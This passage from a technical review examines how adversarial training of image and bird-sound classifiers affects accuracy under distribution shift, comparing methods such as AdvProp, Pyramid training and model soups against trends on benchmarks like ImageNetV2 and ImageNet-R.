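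When one feature is an exact copy of the other, standard training can't distinguish the weights (1, 0) from (½, ½) by their errors, and gradient descent starting from zero weights would end at (½, ½) even without an attack. A weaker correlation removes this ambiguity and isolates the effect of the attack. Suppose that both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the noise in the target has variance 0.01. With enough data, standard training finds (1, 0), and its error stays at 0.01 after the correlation drops to zero. Minimising the theorem's formula for an l2 attack with ε = 0.5 gives weights of about (0.70, 0.25), which raise the clean error to 0.03 before the correlation drops and 0.16 afterwards. An l∞ attack with the same ε gives about (0.93, 0), with an error of 0.015 both before and after.

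Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the budget under l1 and l2 attacks, but under l∞ attacks it appeared only when they enlarged those features. They then broke the correlations by adding random noise. Adversarially trained models that could use all five features were consistently more vulnerable to this shift than those restricted to the core features.

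The theorem concerns expected loss, not training on a finite sample, and it assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs. In a photograph, the same pixels can carry both, as when an object's colour is the spurious feature. The theorem also starts from the ideal standard model, which puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase that weight or leave it at zero. Real standard networks already use backgrounds, as the pasted-background tests showed, so adversarial training could also reduce that reliance.

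### When the core feature is noisy

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a case in which the standard model does use the spurious feature. The label y is +1 or −1, and the core feature is Gaussian with mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise, so at ζ = 0.95 the correlation holds in 95% of training examples.

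Separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, measures how well a feature divides the two classes, where Σ is the feature's covariance. For a single feature with variance 1, m is μ². A core feature with m = 1 gives the correct label 84% of the time by itself, and one with m = 4 does so 98% of the time.

Because the core feature is noisy, the best classifier for the training data also uses the spurious one. Among linear classifiers, the best relative weight w on the spurious feature satisfies

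$$w=\tanh\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{w\,m_1m_2}{m_1+w^2m_2}\right)$$

With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.95, w is about 0.76. The classifier is right on 92% of examples where the correlation holds and 58% where it doesn't. On test data with equal numbers of both, accuracy is 75%, nine points less than the core feature alone would give. Adversarial training could therefore help on this test by reducing w.

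In adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the model does, which makes exact analysis difficult. Wang, Pan and Wang analyse a two-stage stand-in:

1. Fit a classifier to the clean data.
2. Use its gradients to perturb every training example once, then fit a new classifier to the perturbed examples.

In this comparison on balanced test data, adversarial training with l∞ perturbations raises accuracy over a broad range of feature separabilities when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is strong, it raises accuracy only if the core feature is more separable than the spurious one, and it can lower accuracy if the spurious feature is more separable. Training with l2 perturbations gives no consistent gain.

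A rough calculation shows why the l∞ result depends on both ζ and separability. A feature's signal is the average of y times that feature. The core signal is μ₁ and the spurious signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, and an l∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both. The table uses ε = 0.1 and features with variance 1.

| Invented case | Core signal | Spurious signal | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.6, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1 | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 0.2 → 0.1 (−50%) | less spurious |
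| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 | 2 → 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 → 0.8 (−11%) | less spurious |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 → 1.7 (−6%) | more spurious |

An l2 attack instead puts most of its perturbation on the feature with the larger weight. If the spurious correlation is moderate, the core feature has the larger weight, so the attack damages it more than the spurious feature.

This may explain why some l∞ networks relied less on backgrounds than standard networks did. But Wang, Pan and Wang tested only linear classifiers on synthetic two-dimensional Gaussian data. Adversarial training that updated the attack at every step gave results similar to the two-stage version. The theoretical plots use ε = 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the changes in accuracy are small. The separability of backgrounds and objects is also hard to measure in real photographs, so the theory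 doesn't yet predict which natural shifts l∞ training would help with.

### Robust features and core features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, divide useful features by whether they stay useful under attack. They define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning it is correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every image. A useful feature is non-robust if its correlation does not remain positive under these perturbations.

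"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that non-robust features carry real information by training on images that look mislabelled. For each image, the researchers picked another class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. With randomly chosen classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. In a harder version, they replaced each class with the same other class every time, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

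Adversarial training discourages a network from using such features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two Gaussian classes with opposite means and a shared covariance Σ. Under an l2 attack with a small enough budget, adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is close to zero for small budgets. Suppose that two features have equal means but variances of 0.01 and 1. A standard classifier gives the first feature 100 times the weight of the second, because it is so much less noisy. With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances become 0.14 and 1.19, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The classifier thus gives up some accuracy by relying less on a precise feature that small perturbations can disrupt.

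Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a prior, a preference about which features to use that comes from the choice of norm and not from the data. The preference concerns robustness, not whether a feature determines the label, so it doesn't separate core features from spurious ones. These are plausible examples of all four combinations:

| | Hard to alter within the budget | Easy to alter within the budget |
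|---|---|---|
| **Core** | the outline of a dog | the fine pattern of its fur |
| **Spurious** | a green lawn behind it | faint sensor noise from one photographer's camera |

Adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on both features in the middle column. This helps if a shift changes the fur pattern or the sensor noise, but hurts if the shift replaces the lawn.

The findings of Moayeri and colleagues are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues. Moayeri and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, and they cite Ilyas and colleagues as one source of that claim. But a network can be vulnerable because it uses non-robust features and still rely more on a spurious feature such as a lawn when training makes the non-robust features less useful. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features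 in their experiments may differ from the ones that earlier papers blamed for vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images from the original distribution, so their experiments don't show which non-robust features would still predict the label with a new photographer or in a new room.

### What decides the sign of the effect

If a shift breaks a spurious correlation, the sign of τ depends on how much the standard model used the spurious feature and on whether the attack weakens that feature more than the core ones. In the regression model, the standard solution doesn't use the spurious feature, so adversarial training can't improve on it. When the core feature is noisy, l∞ training can help by weakening the spurious feature by a larger proportion than the core feature. Training against an l2 attack is less likely to help in either model, which is consistent with the experiments, where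 l2-trained networks relied more on the background.

If a shift instead damages features that are easy to alter, the robust-features account predicts that adversarial training will help, as long as the remaining features still identify the object. This account would fit the gains on renditions and the losses on ImageNetV2, as would Tsipras and colleagues' example with one strong feature and many weak ones.

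These theories make predictions about τ but not about ρ. In the regression example with a correlation of 0.9, l2 training raises the clean error from 0.01 to 0.03 and the shifted error from 0.01 to 0.16, so τ shows a loss relative to the standard model. Calculating ρ also requires the shifted error expected of a model with a clean error of 0.03. That depends on which other models are in the baseline, and the theorem doesn't specify them.

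## Weak adversarial training as a way to improve accuracy under shift

Some researchers use adversarial perturbations as data augmentation, like random crops or colour changes. They want higher accuracy on ordinary images and accept that a strong attack will still fool the network. Their perturbations are usually small, and they mix the perturbed images with clean ones.

The mild attacks that Taori and colleagues ran show how much protection weak adversarial training gives up. An EfficientNet-B6 trained with AdvProp, the best-known of these methods, falls from 84.8% accuracy on clean images to an average of 50.7% under attack. The ResNet-50 trained only on images perturbed at l∞ with ε = 4/255 falls from 62.4% to about 60%. But the AdvProp network is 22 points more accurate than that ResNet-50 on clean images, and it resists attacks better than an EfficientNet-B6 trained without AdvProp,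 which averages 34.3% under attack.

Higher clean accuracy alone can make τ positive, so a gain reported for weak adversarial training needs the same trend test as a loss reported for strong training.

### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) worked mainly with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B8. A B3 trained only on perturbed images reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 81.7% for standard training. When they trained on perturbed images for 175 epochs and finished on clean ones, the B3 came within 0.2 points of the standard network, and a B7 beat its standard version by 0.3 points. Perturbed images were apparently useful for training as long as they didn't interfere with how the network processes clean ones.

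Xie and colleagues traced the interference to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal feature h using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images:

$$h'=g\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+s$$

The network learns g and s during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. After normalization, but before g and s are applied, the clean images average −0.7 instead of 0, and the perturbed ones average +0.7. Later layers have to process both groups, although the network will receive only clean images in use.

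AdvProp avoids this by giving the perturbed images their own batch-normalisation layers, called auxiliary layers. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the current network, using the auxiliary layers, to make a perturbed copy of each image.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main batch-normalisation layers and compute the loss.
3. Run the perturbed copies through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
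4. Add the two losses and update the network. All the other layers learn from both kinds of image.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer necessary, so the finished network is the same size as a standard one.

AdvProp uses budgets from ε = 1/255 to 4/255 under the l∞ norm, with one to five attack steps of 1/255 each. The largest of these is also common in strong adversarial training, so AdvProp is weak mainly because half of its training images are clean. Small networks do best with the smallest budget. A B0 reaches 77.6% clean accuracy at 1/255 and 77.1% at 4/255, while a B7 does slightly better at 4/255. Strictly enforcing the limit doesn't seem to matter much, since a B7 reached 85.3% when trained without the projection back into the ball and 85.2% with it.

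Keeping separate batch-norm statistics for clean and perturbed images, as AdvProp does, helps some networks more than others. Compared with ordinary training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, AdvProp raises clean accuracy by 0.9 points for an EfficientNet-B0 but only 0.1 for an EfficientNet-B7. Relative to standard training, the ordinary mixture lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raises it by 0.4.

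The table compares standard training with AdvProp. Both use AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image edits. Stylized ImageNet consists of repainted photographs. The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-A | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 | 62.9 → 57.8 |
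| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 | 62.3 → 56.2 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 34.5 → 40.6 | 20.9 → 25.9 | 60.6 → 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 | 59.4 → 52.9 |

ImageNet-A is the only natural shift among the three shifted sets. The B7's seven-point gain on it looks like strong evidence that AdvProp helps on difficult real photographs.

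### How much of the gain clean accuracy explains

Clean accuracy accounts for essentially all of AdvProp's gain on ImageNet-A. The B5 trained with AdvProp has 84.3% clean accuracy and scores 34.4% on ImageNet-A, nearly the same as the slightly larger standard B6, which has 84.2% and scores 34.5%. Between the standard B5 and B7, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about ten points on ImageNet-A. If that trend continues a little beyond the B7, the most accurate standard network, then the 0.7 points of clean accuracy that AdvProp adds to the B7 account for its whole seven-point gain on ImageNet-A.

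Taori and colleagues measured ρ for the same family on ImageNetV2. In the table below, the arrows go from AutoAugment alone to AutoAugment with AdvProp. The fourth column is the change in clean accuracy multiplied by 1.11, the slope of the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to standard models.

| Network | Clean | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Gain predicted from clean accuracy | Change in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
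| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.72 → 78.54 | −0.07 → −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.05 → 81.09 | +0.17 → +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.55 → 82.69 | +0.17 → +0.42 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.63 → 84.30 | +0.25 → +0.51 | +0.74 | +0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.13 → 84.76 | +0.14 → +0.75 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.33 → 85.09 | +0.32 → +0.66 | +0.84 | +0.34 |

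For the B7, the gain on ImageNetV2 is about 1.2 points, and higher clean accuracy explains roughly 0.8 of it. The remaining 0.34 points amount to 34 photographs out of 10,000. Ordinary ResNet-50s with nearly the same clean accuracy differ in ρ by more than a point, so a change this small in a single pair of networks is weak evidence of an effect. But ρ is higher with AdvProp in all five networks from B3 to B7, which makes a small real effect plausible. Among the smaller networks, ρ is lower with AdvProp for the B1 and B2 and higher for the B0.

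On renditions, by contrast, the best AdvProp model in the same collection beats the trend. It scores 57.8% on ImageNet-R, 7.5 points above the 50.3% predicted for a standard model with the same clean accuracy (ρ = +7.5). AdvProp may not account for the whole gain, because these networks also trained with AutoAugment. Taori and colleagues suggest measuring AdvProp's own contribution by training a ResNeXt with it, since their other strong models on ImageNet-R use that architecture.

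These figures are compatible with the general finding of Taori and colleagues that robustness methods rarely improve accuracy on new photographs beyond the trend. Xie and colleagues report total accuracy, which AdvProp does raise, so τ is positive for the larger networks. But AdvProp adds almost nothing beyond the trend on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A. Someone who only wants more correct answers on new photographs can still benefit from AdvProp, if no method that takes less compute gives the same gain.

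### Equal computation and ordinary augmentation

AdvProp takes much more compute than standard training, which needs one pass through the network per image. With K attack steps, AdvProp needs K passes for the attack, one to train on the clean image and one to train on the perturbed image. The total is K + 2 passes, or seven with the usual five steps.

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, tested adversarial training with the same total compute as standard training. To reduce compute, their method attacks only 20% of the images, uses a single attack step, and reuses the gradients from the attack to update the network. It also shortens training from 105 epochs to 87 to offset the remaining extra computation. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, with compute relative to standard training.

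| Training | Cost | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1× | 76.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0 | 42.3 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 3× | 77.5 | 39.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8 | 31.7 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one step, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9 | 36.5 | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5 | 38.2 | 56.4 |

When the original five-step method is limited to the compute of standard training, its accuracy falls by more than nine points on clean images and almost five on ImageNet-R. This is a harsh test, because the limit allows only 15 epochs, which would be too few for most training methods. Fast AdvProp improves ImageNet-R accuracy by 1.9 points with no extra compute. The gain is smaller for larger networks, at 0.9 points for a ResNet-101 and 1.5 for a ResNet-152.

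The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much accuracy AdvProp adds on renditions (ImageNet-R) beyond what its higher clean accuracy predicts. From the standard ResNet-50 to the standard ResNet-152, clean accuracy rises by 2.1 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by 4.2, or about two points for each point of clean accuracy. At that rate, five-step AdvProp's 0.8-point gain in clean accuracy predicts 1.6 points of its 6.0-point gain on ImageNet-R, leaving about 4.4 unexplained. One-step AdvProp gains 1.3 points of clean accuracy, which predicts 2.6 points of its 3.2-point gain on ImageNet-R and leaves only 0.6. Fast AdvProp gains 1.9 points on ImageNet-R, about 1.3 more than the trend predicts.

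The trend is uncertain because it is based on only three standard networks. Still, of the two full-length AdvProp runs, the one with the stronger attack has a clear effect beyond the trend, while the one with the highest clean accuracy has little. Attacks that are best for clean accuracy may therefore be too weak to change much about how a network handles paintings and cartoons.

The extra computation could instead go toward training a larger network. A standard ResNet-152 takes roughly three times as much computation to train as a standard ResNet-50, about the same as one-step AdvProp. It scores 40.5% on ImageNet-R with 78.3% clean accuracy, both slightly higher than the scores of the ResNet-50 trained with one-step AdvProp. However, the larger network also needs more computation to run after training, which AdvProp avoids.

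Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, is an even stronger alternative. In tests by Mei and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup for 180 epochs scored 41.0% on ImageNet-R without adversarial perturbations. This was 4.7 points above standard training and took about 1.7 times the compute, while five-step AdvProp gained 6.0 points with seven times the compute. Adding Fast AdvProp to Mixup raised the score by another 0.7 points. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, did less well, scoring 35.2%, slightly below standard training.

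The EfficientNet results are mixed on whether AdvProp helps more than ordinary augmentation. Xie and colleagues started with a B7 that used only basic image processing and had 84.0% clean accuracy. AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp 0.9 and the two together 1.2. For a B0, AutoAugment added 0.5 points and AdvProp 0.3. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image edits, is a useful control on corrupted images. In Taori and colleagues' collection, a B7 trained with RandAugment averages 69.1% accuracy across corruptions, against 68.9% for AdvProp and 62.8% for AutoAugment. But for the B5, RandAugment reaches only 63.4% and AdvProp 67.8%. RandAugment gives the B7 about half of AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy, and its ρ on ImageNetV2 is only +0.11.

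### Perturbations with more structure

An ordinary attack chooses the change to each pixel separately, so it mostly produces fine noise. Pyramid Adversarial Training, which Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues proposed in 2021 for vision transformers, combines patterns at several scales. The coarse patterns change whole blocks of pixels together, more like a shadow or a change in lighting. The perturbation has the form

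$$\delta=\sum_{s}m_s\,C(\delta_s)$$

where δₛ is the pattern at scale s, C keeps it within its limit, and mₛ sets its strength. A multiplier above 1 lets a coarse pattern change the image by more than the basic pixel limit.

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers with several of these methods using the same basic recipe, so the comparison is fairer than one between released models. The table gives percent accuracy. "Fully adversarial" means training only on images perturbed within an l∞ bound of ε = 4/255, and MAE first trains a network to fill in hidden patches. "V2 above line" is again a rough version of ρ, based on Recht and colleagues' line.

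| Training | Clean | ImageNetV2 | V2 above line | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6 | 71.4 | −0.1 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
| MAE, then standard | 83.1 | 72.8 | +0.8 | 37.9 | 49.3 | 35.7 |
| AdvProp | 83.4 | 73.2 | +0.8 | 34.8 | 53.0 | 39.3 |
| Pyramid | 83.1 | 72.5 | +0.4 | 32.7 | 51.8 | 38.6 |
| Fully adversarial | 76.9 | 64.8 | −0.3 | 12.4 | 55.8 | 40.1 |

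AdvProp and Pyramid training beat the standard network on every test in the table, so τ is positive throughout. AdvProp gains 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, and its higher clean accuracy explains 0.8 of them. The remaining 1.0 point is not evidence that adversarial perturbations have a special benefit, because the MAE network, which was trained without them, is just as far above the line. MAE also gains more on ImageNet-A than either adversarial method.

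The adversarial methods outperform MAE on renditions and sketches. The Pyramid network's clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of MAE's, but it scores 2.5 points higher on ImageNet-R and 2.9 higher on ImageNet-Sketch. AdvProp leads MAE by 3.7 and 3.6 points, with only 0.3 points more clean accuracy. Full adversarial training gains the most on both sets but loses much accuracy on photographs. The weak methods achieve roughly half to four-fifths of those gains without the losses on photographs.

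Weak adversarial training may improve accuracy on renditions less than full adversarial training because it seems to reduce reliance on texture less. In the same comparison, when pictures have conflicting shape and texture, the standard network chooses the shape on 30.5% of them, compared with 37.3% after Pyramid training, 39.0% after AdvProp and 59.5% after full adversarial training.

Pyramid training doesn't beat plain AdvProp on any test in this table, so its coarse patterns show no advantage here. Results for a faster variant also depend heavily on the rest of the training recipe. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) uses one set of patterns for all images and updates it with gradients that training computes anyway. From a baseline of 72.9%, this raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 2.0 points in 26.6 hours of training, while a per-image version gained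 0.6 points in 36.5 hours. With different augmentation and a baseline of about 79.8%, the shared patterns gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Much of the benefit may therefore be ordinary regularisation that good augmentation already provides.

MAT, the structured-prior method with one perturbation per training domain, also relies on shared patterns. It improves on standard training by an average of one point, so τ is positive, but ρ is unknown because no trend for standard models is available on those test collections.

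Discrete adversarial training, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, moves further from pixel noise. It represents an image as a grid of entries from a learned visual codebook, searches for changes to those entries that raise the loss, and trains on the decoded image. Replacing one entry can alter the texture or shape of a whole patch, so the result may lie well outside the usual lp ball. A fair test of this method needs a second network trained on images that passed through the same encoder and decoder without an attack. Otherwise, any gain could come from the altered look of the decoded images rather than from the attack.

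### Small budgets and common corruptions

A simpler option is to keep standard adversarial training but use smaller perturbations. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tried this for common corruptions such as noise and blur. According to Croce and colleagues, the resulting networks were competitive with those from other methods on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but only with a carefully chosen norm and perturbation size.

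These shifts are synthetic, so success on them is weak evidence of success on natural ones. Having to tune the budget is also a practical problem, because the best setting for one kind of shift may be wrong for another, and each new setting normally requires another training run.

### Mixing the weights of different networks

Croce and colleagues avoid repeated training by averaging the weights of networks that are robust to different attacks, a mixture known as a model soup. If θ¹ to θⁿ are the parameters of n networks, the soup has the parameters

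$$\theta^{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\theta^{i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1$$

The networks averaged in a soup all start from the same vision transformer, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally give a useless result. This transformer was adversarially trained against l∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. Some copies of it become robust to l2 and l1 attacks after brief fine-tuning, and another becomes an accurate ordinary classifier after 100 epochs on clean images.

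The mixing weights can be negative. With a weight of 1.4 on a robust network and −0.4 on an ordinary one, the soup is

$$1.4\,\theta^{\text{robust}}-0.4\,\theta^{\text{ordinary}}=\theta^{\text{robust}}+0.4\,(\theta^{\text{robust}}-\theta^{\text{ordinary}})$$

This moves past the robust network, away from the ordinary one. For most test sets, Croce and colleagues chose the weights by trying 460 combinations on 1,000 labelled images from the shifted set. About 100 images were enough for a stable choice. The table compares soups with a much simpler method that uses the same labels to pick the better of the standard and fully adversarial networks for each test.

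| Choice | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two networks | 71.4 | 28.0 | 55.8 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| One soup for all tests | 72.0 | 34.3 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 38.5 |
| A separate soup for each test | 72.0 | 38.3 | 56.4 | 40.7 | 67.0 |

The separate soups average 64.2% accuracy across eight test sets, compared with 60.1% for AdvProp. About 3.5 of these 4.1 points come from the pictures with conflicting cues. The result on those pictures is the weakest part of the comparison, because all 1,280 test images were used to search for the best weights. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a separate soup beats the fully adversarial network by only 0.6 points, and on ImageNet-A it is about as accurate as MAE.

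The single soup's clean accuracy is 82.5%, slightly below the standard network's, but it is more accurate on all four natural test sets, by 0.6 points on ImageNetV2, 6.3 on ImageNet-A, 5.9 on ImageNet-R and 5.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. Higher clean accuracy can't explain these gains. However, some of the improvement may come from the extra 100 epochs of training, and the search had access to labelled images from every shift. AdvProp, which needs no such images, still has a higher mean.

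The weights in the best soups match the earlier split between photographs and drawings. The network trained further on clean images gets most of the weight for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, while the l∞-robust network gets most of it for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the images with conflicting cues. A user can therefore choose the kind of network for a new shift from a few labelled examples, but this is adaptation to a known shift, which is a different task from staying accurate under an unknown one.

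### Bird sounds

The clearest gains outside photography come from *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. Its networks identify bird species from spectrograms, which are images of the strength of each frequency in a recording over time. Most training recordings focus on a single bird, while the test recordings come from fixed microphones in places such as the Amazon Basin and Hawaii and include background noise and overlapping calls. Nobody altered the test recordings to create this difference, so it is the audio counterpart of a natural shift.

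The training adds a TRADES penalty to the ordinary loss on clean recordings, using a one-step l∞ attack with ε = 0.1 standard deviations of the spectrogram values. The main score is class mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. Across seven test sets, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a spectrogram with learned examples of each species. The largest gains were on the Amazon recordings, where the scores rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32, respectively.

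Accuracy improved less than this ranking score. The share of recordings in which the network's top answer was a species present rose from 56% to 57% for the ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet. So τ is positive on average by either measure, but the change in accuracy varied widely between sites. The ConvNeXt gained nine points on the Amazon recordings but lost eight in the High Sierra Nevada and five in Hawaii.

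It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting perturbed inputs, because the training method perturbs the network's weights too, which can improve generalisation by itself. On the recordings used to choose the budget, the ConvNeXt's score rose from 0.47 to 0.53 at ε = 0.001, and only to 0.56 with a budget a hundred times larger. AudioProtoPNet's corresponding scores were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.59. About two-thirds of the gain was therefore present when the inputs were barely changed. Even perturbations this small can do some harm, since a ten-step attack of the same size lowers a standard network's score by roughly a sixth. Training with the weight perturbations alone would show how much the input perturbations add.

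The gains tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the gain was 0.43 for this form of training and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal features. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

As with AdvProp, the networks remain easy to attack. They were trained with ε = 0.1, but a ten-step attack on their answers with half that budget removes nearly all of their performance. Their gains on noisy field recordings therefore don't come from robustness to worst-case changes of the size used in training. Testing whether they also beat the trend among standard networks would require scores from a large collection of such networks, like the one for ImageNet, on held-out recordings of the kind used in training.

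## Transfer learning from adversarially trained models

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and retrain part or all of it on labelled images from a new task, such as identifying aircraft or bird species. This is called transfer learning. Adversarially trained networks sometimes do better on the new task than standard ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy.

Higher accuracy after retraining means that the ImageNet features were a better starting point for the new task. It doesn't show that the original classifier would have handled the new images without retraining, because the retrained network has already learned from labelled examples of them and the test contains no unseen shift. This accuracy is easy to mistake for robustness to distribution shift. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), for example, treat it as a form of generalisation to a new domain in *Adversarially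 Robust Models may not Transfer Better*.

### Results on twelve tasks

Salman and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks on twelve classification tasks, using two kinds of transfer. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the ImageNet weights and trains only a new final layer, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. For each task, they chose the best of four architectures and, for adversarial training, the best of nine l2 budgets. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for standard and then for adversarial training on ImageNet.

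| New task | Fixed features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 → 95.5 | 97.7 → 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 → 81.2 | 86.2 → 89.2 |
| Cars | 44.5 → 51.4 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 → 44.2 | 86.2 → 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 → 69.3 | 88.6 → 89.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0 → 92.5 | 94.9 → 95.7 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 → 50.8 | 75.9 → 76.4 |
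| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9 → 85.2 | 86.5 → 87.9 |
| Flowers | 91.8 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 → 92.1 | 94.4 → 94.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3 → 70.4 | 76.1 → 77.1 |

With fixed features, the average gain is 5.2 points, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of it. The other ten tasks gain 2.7 points on average. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is less than one point, and adversarial training falls slightly behind on flowers and pets. These smaller gains matter more in practice because full fine-tuning is much more accurate on most of the tasks, reaching 86% on aircraft, for example, compared with 44% for fixed features.

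### Weak and strong budgets

The best budget varies widely between tasks. The next table shows fixed-feature accuracy for a ResNet-50 at three l2 budgets, measured on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. For the last three columns, Salman and colleagues shrank every image of the new task to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image, then enlarged it again before training and testing.

| New task | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 | Shrunk: ε = 0 | Shrunk: ε = 0.5 | Shrunk: ε = 3 |
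|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 58.0 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 73.1 | 78.9 |
| Food | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| SUN397 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 23.6 | 31.4 | 33.9 |

At ε = 3, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 beats the standard one on three of the twelve original tasks (aircraft and the two CIFAR datasets) and is 11 points worse on Birdsnap. At ε = 0.05, which barely reduces ImageNet accuracy, it is ahead on nine tasks, though often by less than a point. Weak adversarial training is therefore the safer choice for transfer to photographs of ordinary size, but when the images are shrunk, the network trained at ε = 3 wins on all twelve tasks.

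Salman and colleagues attribute this to how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel value, by δ. A standard network can learn to tell them apart however small δ is, but adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes smaller than ε, so it misses the difference if δ is below ε. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into roughly a 7 × 7 block, which makes the difference about seven times as large in the l2 norm. A network trained with a large ε can then still detect it.

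But shrinking images also removes fine detail, which standard networks depend on more than adversarially trained ones. That loss of detail would produce much the same results even if the distance between classes played no role. Either way, the very large gains on CIFAR are weak evidence about transfer to sharp photographs.

### Does the choice of budget flatter adversarial training?

Choosing ε separately for each task gives adversarial training nine attempts where standard training gets one. Salman and colleagues partly correct for this by choosing ε with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. This removes the advantage from lucky training runs, but they don't describe a separate set of validation images, so an ε that happens to suit the test images could keep its advantage.

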